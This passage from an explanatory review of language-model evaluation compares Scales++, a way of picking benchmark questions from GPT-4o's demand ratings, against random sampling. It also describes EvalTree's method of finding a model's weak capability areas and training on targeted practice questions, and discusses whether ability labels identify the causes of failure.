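Their method uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of ADeLe's scales, covering cognitive competencies and knowledge. It sorts the questions into groups with similar ratings, picks one question from each group, and weights the model's answer by the size of the group to get a first estimate. It then uses the answers to make a second estimate, based on how quickly the model's success falls as each demand rises, and combines the two.

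Bean and colleagues tested the method on 95 models and 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. They also tested a "Lite" version, in which a small neural network imitates GPT-4o's ratings. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true totals, in percentage points.

| Questions asked | Random choice | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 71) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
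| 0.5% (about 143) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% (about 287) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% (about 573) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With about 71 questions, the ratings reduced the error by a point. With larger samples, they were no better than choosing questions at random, allowing for variation between repeated runs. They helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With a 1% sample, the average error for six recent models was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random choice.

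The main advantage of Scales++ over most earlier methods is that it can choose questions without the answers of hundreds of other models. Random choice has the same advantage and doesn't need ratings. Rating 28,659 questions on 16 scales takes about 459,000 calls to GPT-4o. Asking each model 72 more random questions would reduce the error further, from 4.2 points to 2.7. If every call costs the same, asking the extra questions is cheaper than rating for anyone testing fewer than about 6,000 models. The Lite version avoids most of the expense of rating, since it can rate all the questions in under 20 minutes.

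### Training a model on its weak labels

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, tested whether a model's weaknesses reappear on new questions. They used part of a benchmark to build a tree that groups questions by capability, and picked out the groups on which a model scored well below a chosen threshold. Then they assigned new questions to the groups by the similarity of their descriptions. The models generally scored below the threshold on the new questions in the weak groups too. The result also held when the tree was built from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the new questions came from another benchmark, which covers college mathematics.

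Zeng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that targeted its weaknesses on MATH. A language model wrote each question and its answer, based on a weakness picked at random from the list. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of questions written to fit a general description of the benchmark. The copy trained on targeted questions gained 2.5 times as much accuracy on MATH as the other copy. Targeted questions also produced the largest gain when they repeated the experiment with a different model on a programming benchmark.

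These gains are in total accuracy, so they don't show whether scores on the weak labels improved. Listing weaknesses might help with everything by making the practice questions more varied, though variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because two other ways of listing weaknesses also gave varied descriptions but led to smaller gains. To measure the change on the weak labels, researchers would need to compare the scores on each label before and after training, both for this model and for the copy with general practice.

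Even a higher score on the weak label after targeted training could be misleading, because a model can learn a method that works only with the words in its practice questions, as one model did on Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems. The test questions therefore need different wording from the practice questions.

### What a good forecast leaves undecided

A label can help predict failure even if it doesn't describe the cause. The random forest treats ADeLe's ratings as columns of numbers, so its predictions would stay the same if someone swapped the names "logical reasoning" and "forming concepts". A high AUROC therefore shows that the columns contain useful information, but not that they are named correctly.

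The labels may mostly reflect how difficult a question is overall. Questions that demand a lot of logic also tend to be long, unusual and demanding in other ways, so a high rating for logic can correctly predict a wrong answer even if the model's logic is fine. Zhou and colleagues say their method allows causal explanations, because a model whose ability is below a question's demand should fail for that reason. Testing this would require changing one demand while keeping the others the same, for example by rewriting a puzzle so that it needs fewer logical steps but is just as long and unfamiliar.

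Researchers could also compare questions that are equally hard overall. Suppose models on average answer half of the counting questions and half of the questions about beliefs correctly. A difficulty rating would predict the same score on both sets. If the labels correctly identify the skills the questions require, a model that counts well but tracks beliefs poorly should do better on the counting questions, and a model with the opposite profile should do worse on them. Choosing a model by its skill scores comes closest to this test, because it depends on differences between models that a shared difficulty rating can't predict.

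A label can correctly predict that a model will do badly even when the cause isn't a lack of skill. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On requests labelled "inclusive and ethical communication", GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. Many of these requests were for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that provided it over models that refused. The label would correctly predict that GPT-4 would lose votes on similar requests, but training GPT-4 to communicate better wouldn't address the reason it lost them.
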